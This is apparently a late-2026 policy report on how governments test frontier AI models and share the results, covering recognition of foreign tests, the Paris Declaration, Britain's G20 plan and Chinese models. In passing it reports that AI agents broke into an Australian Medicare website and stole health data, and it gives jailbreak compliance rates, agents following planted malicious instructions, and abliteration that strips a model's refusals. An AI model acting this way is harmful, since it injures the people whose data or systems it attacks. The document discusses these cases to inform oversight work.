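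Members limit which certificates they recognise. The standard has seven levels of assurance, which reflect how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Members used to accept certificates up to level 4, but in 2014 they cut this to level 2 for most products. They still recognise higher levels when laboratories test a product against detailed requirements that the members wrote together for that type of product. Members intended the change to make results more comparable and easier to reproduce. They can also refuse recognition where it would conflict with their laws, especially for products that will protect classified information. A certificate never obliges a government to buy the product.

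For frontier AI, this precedent gives much more reason for optimism about building institutions than about testing quickly enough. A certification commonly takes months and covers one version of a product in one configuration. Developers change a model's safeguards and surrounding software after release, sometimes within days of learning about a jailbreak. A certificate for the original version could soon be out of date, and requiring retesting after every change could delay urgent repairs.

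The tests also differ in aim. A Common Criteria laboratory mostly checks whether a product does what its manufacturer claims, while testers of frontier models look for abilities the developer may not know about. A negative result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. In that respect, a biology uplift study or a search for jailbreaks resembles the deeper levels of testing that Common Criteria members have been reluctant to recognise without detailed common requirements. If the Network's members followed the same path, they would start by recognising results on a fixed set of automated tests and simple cyber tasks.

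### The nearest things to recognition

No arrangement like this exists for frontier AI, but some of the laws leave room for one. Two provisions of the Code of Practice do so, though neither requires the EU to accept a foreign test. One lets signatories rely on international standards that cover the Code's requirements. The other lists the Network, under its old name, as a possible source of information about systemic risks if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose.

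The requirement for independent external evaluators is more promising. An evaluator must be independent of the company, have relevant expertise and protect confidential information. These criteria do not appear to exclude AISI or CAISI. A company could ask one of them to test its model and include the report in its submission to the AI Office. The Office might not need to repeat the tests, but it would remain free to draw its own conclusions from the evidence. Governments could begin this form of recognition without a treaty.

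Including an institute's findings in a report to Brussels would work better with AISI than with CAISI. Classified work is hard to include in such a report, and CAISI's mandate includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Bloomberg notes that the planned EU investigations could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. CAISI might not want its findings used as evidence in those investigations.

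In a narrower example, California's SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting scheme in place of a separate report. Incident reports are easier to recognise than test results, because the receiving government needs prompt and accurate facts but does not have to accept anyone's judgement of a model's abilities.

### The case for one standard

The most common argument for a single standard is that it would avoid duplicated work. If all ten members of the Network wanted 20 business days with a model and took turns, testing would take 200 business days, or 40 weeks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only 12 weeks after Mythos 5. Companies would have to choose between delaying releases and leaving most governments out.

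This is mostly a future problem, though. Few governments regularly test unreleased models, and the British and American institutes showed in 2024 that they could do so at the same time. For now, the duplication is mainly in paperwork. After a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory of the EU's Code has five days to make an initial report, New York will allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days. A company could meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, but it would still have to work out whether the incident met each law's definition. This extra work is irritating, but it does not seriously hinder a company with billions in revenue from releasing models.

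There is stronger evidence that a single standard could also close gaps, but only if governments choose the right one. The example model has a dangerous ability, yet only one of the seven systems in the table, the EU's, covers it. If every government adopted the EU's threshold, all of them would cover the model, but if they all adopted 10²⁶, none would, including the EU.

The third argument is that companies will shop for lenient rules. There is less evidence of this than one might expect, partly because companies can't escape the rules simply by moving their headquarters. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating there, and the EU's applies to models on its market. A company could stop training just below a threshold, but better methods more easily explain Anthropic's use of fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Meta more clearly avoided commitments it disliked when it refused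 to sign the Code, though the Act still applied to it. Shopping may become more common if regulators begin to accept tests from abroad, since companies could then choose among testers.

### The case for several

Independent replication is the best reason to keep more than one standard, or at least more than one tester. In 2024, Singapore's first score for Llama was wrong, largely because of Singapore's own software, and a comparison with two other institutes exposed the error. The British and American results for o1 supported different conclusions because the institutes had chosen different puzzles. A single approved test would have hidden that disagreement. But institutes that share a mistake can all confirm the wrong answer, as the faulty task in the July 2025 exercise shows.

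Replication only helps if people can compare the results, so the institutes would still need a shared core of tests and a common format for records, even if each also developed its own methods.

Separate rules also let governments experiment and learn from one another, though this improves policy only if they check whether an idea has worked before adopting it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom's hope that the law would shape policy "beyond our borders", and other states have since followed it. New York adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds, which its governor called a "unified benchmark" in the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, but set a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois then added audits. But the states also copied the 10²⁶ compute threshold, which now looks like the weakest part of California's law.

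The remaining argument against a single standard is that it could fail all at once. Trump ended Biden's federal reporting duty in one day, but California passed a disclosure law within nine months, and the EU's rules were unaffected. Singapore and Britain kept the joint exercises going when the United States stepped back. If everyone had relied on one American standard, a change of president could have disrupted all of these laws and exercises.

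Having several rulebooks spreads the risk less widely than it seems to, because most of the leading developers are in one country, the United States. The June export-control directive cut off every foreign user and tester of Anthropic's two best models, regardless of their own countries' laws. The EU can fine a company for refusing access to a model on the EU market, but it cannot make the US government permit the export of a model that has never been on that market.

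For the example model, the most useful arrangement would be for at least two institutes to run the same core biology tests separately, exchange their records and each add tests of its own. The AI Office could use both reports, Britain could use them to put pressure on the company, and California could require the company to publish a summary. The three jurisdictions could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but they would have to agree to let each other see the evidence, which would be difficult.

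## Agreements on testing made without the United States

Governments would find it easier to share test evidence if they first agreed on what a test report should contain. Since September 2026, several groups of governments have tried to write common principles for testing. The United States has signed none of these texts, though some of the leading American developers have backed them.

| Text | Date | Who has backed it | What it would mean for testing |
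|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | About 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory tests before release; perhaps an international body |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | A common framework, a standard format and a public repository for results |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and others | No specific tests; a general promise of safe and transparent design |
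| Manchester Compact | Planned for November 2027 | Proposed by the UK for the G20 | Independent checks on how developers manage risk |

### A call for mandatory testing

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, initiated the September call, published as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) says companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and should give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The signatories want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states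 together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the Commission. Finland had two, its president and its prime minister. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing. Five of the Network's ten members were on the first list: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore.

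The meaning of "mandatory" is unclear here, because the leaders addressed that request to companies rather than to parliaments. A company can require its own staff to test every model, but without a law, outsiders can do little if it stops. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so the call would change little for the eight EU countries on the list. For Australia, Canada, Kenya or Singapore, taking the call literally would presumably require new legislation.

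The proposed institution would be a much bigger change. Before it could convene states because a model had crossed a threshold, somebody would have to define the threshold, test the model and persuade governments to believe the result, none of which the call does. The institution would also need access to American models, which a UN body would probably find harder to get than AISI has.

Singapore's signature is interesting because its institute has helped lead all three of the Network's joint exercises. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that risks that cross borders need international safeguards. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, added that practical work must back up the cooperation, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the leaders'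 calls for coordination but wanted "practical solutions" (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

### Burnham and Trump at the UN

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker" and use its G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the Assembly that the United States rejected outright any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

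Trump objected to control, but governments can measure a model together without agreeing to control it. The United States has stayed in the Network on roughly those terms. But his words would be hard to reconcile with an international body that verifies companies' safety practices, or with the mandatory testing the other leaders had just asked for.

Burnham did not sign the September call, though he promised that Britain's G20 plan would bring in initiatives like Norway's. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, told him that the signatories were Britain's "natural allies" and that he should have joined them. Jones also thought AISI's special access to American models was part of the reason for staying close to Washington. According to the Armenian site Mitk, a person familiar with the government's thinking said it feared signing formal agreements at that stage would alienate the White House.

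If so, the caution achieved little, because the White House's request that developers make AISI wait for new models became public the same week. The caution also had a drawback with Britain's other partners. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented the UK in UN work on AI, warned that France, Canada and the EU might push Britain out of its coordinating role if they could.

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address it, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). The Council can bind every UN member, unlike the groups behind the other texts. But the US and China can each veto its decisions, so it could hardly impose a testing system that either opposed. The signatories in Paris later listed the meeting among the efforts that had prepared the ground for cooperation.

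### Who signed in Paris

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a remote meeting with a different group of governments and companies on 9 November. Early reports differed on who had signed the resulting declaration. BetaKit reported six countries and ten companies. Canada's announcement, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), also listed six countries, along with signatories that included the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society organisations.

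The Dutch government published a fuller list of countries the next day in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI is not on this list, and neither are the US, China, Google or Meta.

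Canada, France, Japan and the UK were the only four of the Network's ten members to sign. Of these, only Canada is also on the first list for the September call. South Korea and the United States are the only members on neither list, so eight of the ten have endorsed common standards in one text or the other. However, the UK and Singapore, whose institutes have led the most joint testing, endorsed different texts.

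The UK probably found this declaration easier to sign than the September call, which France and Japan had also stayed out of. The declaration doesn't mention mandatory testing or propose a new international body. Its signatories promise only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reports would help. It is less ambitious than the call, but its plans for publishing results are considerably more useful to testers.

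### A common framework and a shared repository

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. It would focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, a much wider scope than that of the cyber benchmark in the American executive order. The framework is to build on existing ones, and the Network's guide to automated evaluations is an obvious candidate. Because the guide relies heavily on NIST's draft, the agreement could spread American methods even though the United States didn't sign it.

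The most practical promise is to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. Both companies and governments signed, so "our evaluations" seems to include the tests that developers run themselves.

A good format would record the attempts and successes for every task, so that readers could tell whether two scores measured the same thing. The declaration leaves such details open. A format that listed only a model's name, a benchmark and a score would make results look more comparable than they are.

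It also matters who decides which results are sensitive. A company might classify an embarrassing result as sensitive, just as it would a successful jailbreak. If testers published only the results that nobody objected to, models would look safer in the repository than in the full set of tests. The signatories could reduce this problem by listing every test when it begins and later noting any result that was withheld, even if they could not give the reason. They would also have to name the models, which the Network's members did not do when they published scores from their later exercises.

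The declaration recognises the role that the Network "can play" in making methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. It endorses this role but does not instruct the Network to take it on, because four members cannot commit the other six. The Network would be the obvious host for the repository because its members already write joint guidance and include both Britain and Singapore. But hosting it there would involve the United States, and CAISI might object to a format that it thought European regulators would use against American companies. A smaller group could publish a trial version first and invite the others to adopt it.

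### Independent tests and early warnings

The declaration commits developers only weakly to independent evaluation. Governments and companies promise "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" in general terms, but the section for developers says companies will support it where it is proportionate to the risk, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". AISI could cite this wording to request access to a model, but a developer could also cite it to refuse if it had promised the US government the first look.

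The signatories also commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This could help with mutual recognition, because a government could adopt a standard written elsewhere. Recognising a standard is easier than accepting another country's test result, since the government can still have its own institute do the testing. Britain and Canada are already planning security standards that work together "to enable recognition", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

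The third commitment is to share information about incidents and build early warning systems. Governments and companies would try to classify incidents consistently and to share "precursor signals" as well as news of serious harm. In September, Australia's prime minister had told the UN that OpenAI agents had broken into a Medicare website and stolen health data, Mitk reported. In a case like that, other countries could learn from a warning system what to look for. The system would work best if companies also reported near misses, but the declaration sets no deadline for reporting anything.

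Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Common tests could measure how easily someone can do this to each model while its developer can still change the decision to release the weights.

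### Different rules, shared measurements

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges between countries on assessing risk, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). This position fits Japan's AI law, which has no compute threshold and no fines. It is also close to how the Network already works, since members share methods but make their own decisions.

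Takaichi's approach is probably the most realistic basis for wider agreement, because a government that dislikes regulation can publish its test results in the common format without promising to act on them. The Trump administration could in principle do the same. But sharing results would not protect Japan from a dangerous open-weight model released in a country whose government had seen them and decided to do nothing.

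Critics doubt that a voluntary declaration will achieve even this much. Libnanews reported that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that nobody would follow it up. Without regulators, he said, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

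The best argument for these agreements is that common formats and reporting channels take time to develop, and a later law can use them. Global News suggested that a standard format could clarify the cryptic warnings that companies often give about their own models. A vague promise has led to real work before. The countries that met in Seoul in May 2024 said only that they aimed to form a network of institutes, and within six months they had one that was running joint tests.

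But this reply does not answer Martin-Bariteau's point about follow-up. The Network's early exercises happened because particular institutes took responsibility for them. The Paris Declaration makes no one responsible for designing the format or running the repository, so the signatories should start by choosing someone. Companies can also leave the form blank for the models that worry governments most, and only a law or a strong commercial incentive is likely to stop them.

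### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham gave Parliament more detail about his plan on 30 November, soon after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department that he suspected AI tools had enabled. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four "guardrails". People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

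These guardrails are broad enough for governments with very different laws to accept, so the technical standards will matter more. For example, a standard that specified how much access an independent expert needs would add to the Paris text. But enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico article, reports that Burnham and his team were still working on the four principles the weekend before he announced them. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, thought fully developed standards would take years.

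The G20 is an awkward forum for a strong agreement, since it includes the US, China and Russia. On 2 September all its members backed the Carolina Principles, an American text that favours existing rules for each sector and discourages new regulatory bodies for AI. Trump hopes that leaders will formally adopt the principles in December, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Less than three weeks after backing them, Australia, Canada and Germany signed the call for a possible international institution.

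The two positions are not quite contradictory, because the Carolina Principles are non-binding and an international body that wrote standards would not have to regulate anyone. The principles also support open and transparent standards development, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, so Britain could present common test methods as a way of carrying them out. It would find it much harder to present a new body that could inspect companies in the same way.

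Some people in the British government see the work as having two stages, according to enikos.gr. Technical standards would come first, and the companies could largely supervise these themselves. A formal agreement on regulation might follow, but the US, China or both would probably resist it. One senior figure described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", in which countries that agree go ahead without the rest. A Labour MP called it a mess and claimed that neither China nor the US knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

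The timetable is slow by the standards of AI. The Manchester summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham told MPs that agreeing safeguards only then would be too late. Member countries' officials usually settle the outline of a summit agreement in meetings between December and March, so a common report format would have to be ready early in 2027 if Britain wanted the G20 to endorse something that institutes had already tried.

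### The Dumfries House Principles

Companies that did not sign in Paris have supported a more general text. Google DeepMind and Nvidia helped to develop the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of King Charles's September meeting with AI companies in Scotland. The king launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The principles describe caution at the frontier as common sense and call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

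Reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called them signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reported that they had agreed to the text without formally signing it. The distinction makes little practical difference because the principles include no reporting or enforcement. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that facilitated the talks, said the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

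Freedom Bunker reports that red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. Testers could help define these common thresholds. AISI already has tasks that measure the skills a model would need to copy itself, and governments could use them to discuss which results would cross a line. The principles do not define the lines in this way, which may be partly why so many companies could support them.

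### What leverage the coalition has

Most of the leading developers are American, so a group of other governments needs influence over them. Company signatures are the most visible sign of that influence, but they predict access poorly. AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, although Google did not sign the Paris Declaration. Anthropic did sign, but it is still unclear whether AISI has tested Mythos 5.1. A signature may make an unexplained refusal more embarrassing, but it would not help a company defy an American export order.

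The EU adds to the coalition's power because it can restrict European sales of a model that breaks its rules. Britain, Canada and Japan don't have this power but could still benefit from it. A developer that has prepared a detailed safety report for the EU's AI Office could send a copy to other governments with little extra work, leaving out anything that American secrecy rules cover. The Paris signatories could ask for these copies now, without waiting for a new format.

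Relying on Europe has its own risks. Business Standard reported that the Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease its digital rules. A developer could also respond to strict requirements by launching later in Europe. Britain could pass its own law, and officials there have threatened developers with legislation if they are not transparent, according to LBC. That threat would be more persuasive if other large markets planned similar rules, since a company might delay a launch in Britain but not in all of them.

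Britain's skill at testing gives it a gentler kind of leverage. AISI can find faults that companies want to fix, and Burnham has offered its expertise to developers and other countries. Britain's latest budget included another £500 million to be split between frontier testing and cyber defence. AISI also has an opportunity in the United States, where the six companies in Trump's Accord are due to hire external auditors by the end of December. The Accord sets no common method for the audits, so if AISI publishes good standards in time, some auditors might use them to avoid writing their own.

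Public purchasing may be the most neglected option. Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration mentions it, although the declaration says that "clear incentives" can encourage safety. A ministry or health service could buy only from developers that publish their test results in the common format and allow an independent test. If several governments set the same conditions, a company would have to prepare the evidence only once. This would not require a new regulator, so it would also be easier to reconcile with the Carolina Principles.

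A purchasing clause would work best for ordinary office software, where a government can choose another supplier. It would be weaker for the most capable cyber models, because a ministry under attack may need the model more than the developer needs the contract. It would not give testers access to a model that the developer does not sell abroad.

Governments could reduce this dependence by supporting domestic developers. Canada has announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed in Paris. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Britain could gain influence by backing open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. Such support would give governments more alternatives when they buy AI, and their institutes more models to practise on. In the meantime, the institutes would still need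 access to the more advanced American models.

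## Whether China can be part of a common approach

A government that can't get early access to the best American models can usually download the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and other Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models, and China is outside the Network. Even if the ten members agreed on how to test a model and what to do about a bad result, the agreement would not cover the developers whose models spread most freely.

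### What early access is worth when weights are public

When testers find a flaw in a closed model, its developer can delay the launch, add a filter, ban abusive users or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, switch the model off. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do none of this to copies already downloaded. Users can run those copies in private and train them to stop refusing harmful requests.

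Early access to American models still gives defenders a head start on repairs, but only until someone publishes an open-weight model with similar capabilities. The shorter that head start is, the less any government gains from seeing a closed model first.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. It tested the models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier.

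AISI also tested the models in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it is bad at long plans. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than it found.

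Other testers have measured similar gaps.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability | About 8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Cyber tasks | 5.7 months |

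Digital Watch reported CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and The Decoder reported Lyptus Research's. The two figures need not conflict, since a model can be closer to the frontier in hacking than in other areas.

The gap in ability can grow even as the gap in time shrinks, because the frontier is moving faster. If capability doubles every *d* months, a model that is *m* months behind trails by a factor of 2^(m/d). With AISI's older doubling time of eight months, a gap of 6 to 10 months makes the frontier 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable. With its April estimate of four months, a gap of 4 to 7 months makes it 2 to 3.4 times as capable. This rough calculation suggests that defenders now have less time even though open models may be further behind in ability.

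Open models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, though that would help only if the weaker model could sometimes succeed.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST reported that the models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

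Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI together tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable models |
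|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that took full control of the target | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the simulated attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that the model can complete the attack but not how often. The network had no active defenders, and its builders had included a route for the attacker to find.

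CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing, to combine scores from different tests. The method jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance would rise to about 91%. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than the other models' because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

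Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot could have used those days to strengthen the safeguards, but users could have removed them soon after the release.

An obvious objection to these tests is that the testers work for a rival government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and CAISI has a mandate to compare American systems with those of adversaries. Its reports also cover topics such as adoption and political censorship, which are relevant to buyers but have little bearing on whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. A tester who wanted to make a Chinese model look weak could put less work into elicitation.

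The objection is a good reason to check the results, but not to ignore them. ExploitBench is public, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model on it. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models did not look safer than they are. AISI's involvement also helps because Britain has less to gain from an American victory, although a Chinese reader might not consider a close US ally neutral.

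AISI's results also show why one government's headline finding is not enough. NIST reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind on cost. In AISI's 2026 tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, on tasks that both always solved. The findings could both be right, since they covered different models at different dates, but a reader who had seen only NIST's would have had the wrong idea about DeepSeek's costs by mid-2026.

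### Testing inside China

Unlike the US and UK, China already requires companies to assess many chatbots before releasing them to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion and register it with the authorities.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for developers in early 2024. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

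These thresholds are more precise than anything in the EU's Code of Practice, but a good score is weak evidence of whether a model can hack a company or help make a virus, because the thresholds mostly measure other risks. The list of risks begins with political content, such as calls to overthrow the state. The rules also cover services for the public in China, not the publication of weights for use abroad. Kimi K3 presumably met these rules for its Chinese service, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits.

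Chinese institutions have also done work that is much closer to AISI's. In 2025 TC260 revised its AI safety framework, which is guidance rather than law, to cover loss of control and AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception. The laboratory defined "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable levels of risk. It found that no model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

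China's closest equivalent to an AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It connects universities and research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory. A foreign government could work with one of these members on a shared test, but it would need to find out which of them, if any, could speak for the Chinese government.

Chinese developers have also made commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments organised by an industry alliance to test their models for safety problems and be more open about the results. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had already joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in making commitments at the Seoul summit, including one to set thresholds for intolerable risk. These commitments are voluntary, as are most of the American arrangements. Abiri (2026),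 in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggests that the Chinese and American governments should next discuss what developers must do before release.

### Separate meetings in mid-2026

China would rather discuss such duties in a body it helped to found. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and the action plan China published at the same time called for a risk-testing system and for countries to share information about threats. The plan left open who would do the testing and whether other countries would have to accept the results.

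In June 2026 the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France without China and discussed a "trusted partner" framework for access to advanced American models. On 17 June, during the meeting, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join the new organisation (Quartz, 2026). China also promoted training for developing countries and cooperation through the United Nations, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (The Next Web, 2026). The same article noted that poorer countries had not been consulted on the G7's plan and often cannot afford American companies' subscriptions.

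Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) cited the summer's meetings as evidence of a growing split. For testing, the split matters most in countries that belong to neither camp. A health ministry in a poor country may well choose a free Chinese model that it can run on its own computers. If the only detailed safety results come from the American government, the ministry has to rely on an account from China's competitor or do without. The Network offers little help, since Kenya is its only African member.

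### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Direct talks between the United States and China have made limited progress, though more than their public rivalry suggests. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The two sides signed nothing at that meeting (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

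The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in the United States in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, CBS News reported.

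The most important remark for testers came on 10 November, when Bessent said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a modest start, but it is what the Network already does.

Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "reasonable regulations" (Frudd 2026,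 in *Bessent*), but neither side announced anything specific about testing. The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but by early December neither government appeared to have published a result.

The dialogue is vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. A trade dispute stalled the US technology deal with Britain, and the disputes with China are much larger. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In May Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommended discussing chip exports in separate meetings, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But the US tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and on 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain".

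### What rivals could safely share

The two governments can exchange some kinds of information without much trust, but other kinds would be dangerous to share even with a fairly friendly government.

| What they could share | What both would gain | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Less risk of mistaking a runaway agent for an attack | Which systems were exposed |
| Report formats and statistics | Scores that each side can interpret | Very little |
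| Methods for loss-of-control tests | Better ways to detect deception or self-copying | Some skill in running agents |
| Cyber test tasks | Harder and more realistic tests | Methods of attack, and material to train on |
| Biological and chemical test questions | A check on the same dangers | Which steps experts think matter most |

Incident alerts are the most urgent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either government would convince the other that AI agents found inside the other's infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. The Medicare breach in Australia makes the question realistic. But a government could use the alert channel to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. An alert would be more convincing if it came with the agent's logs, although these could reveal the flaw the agent had exploited.

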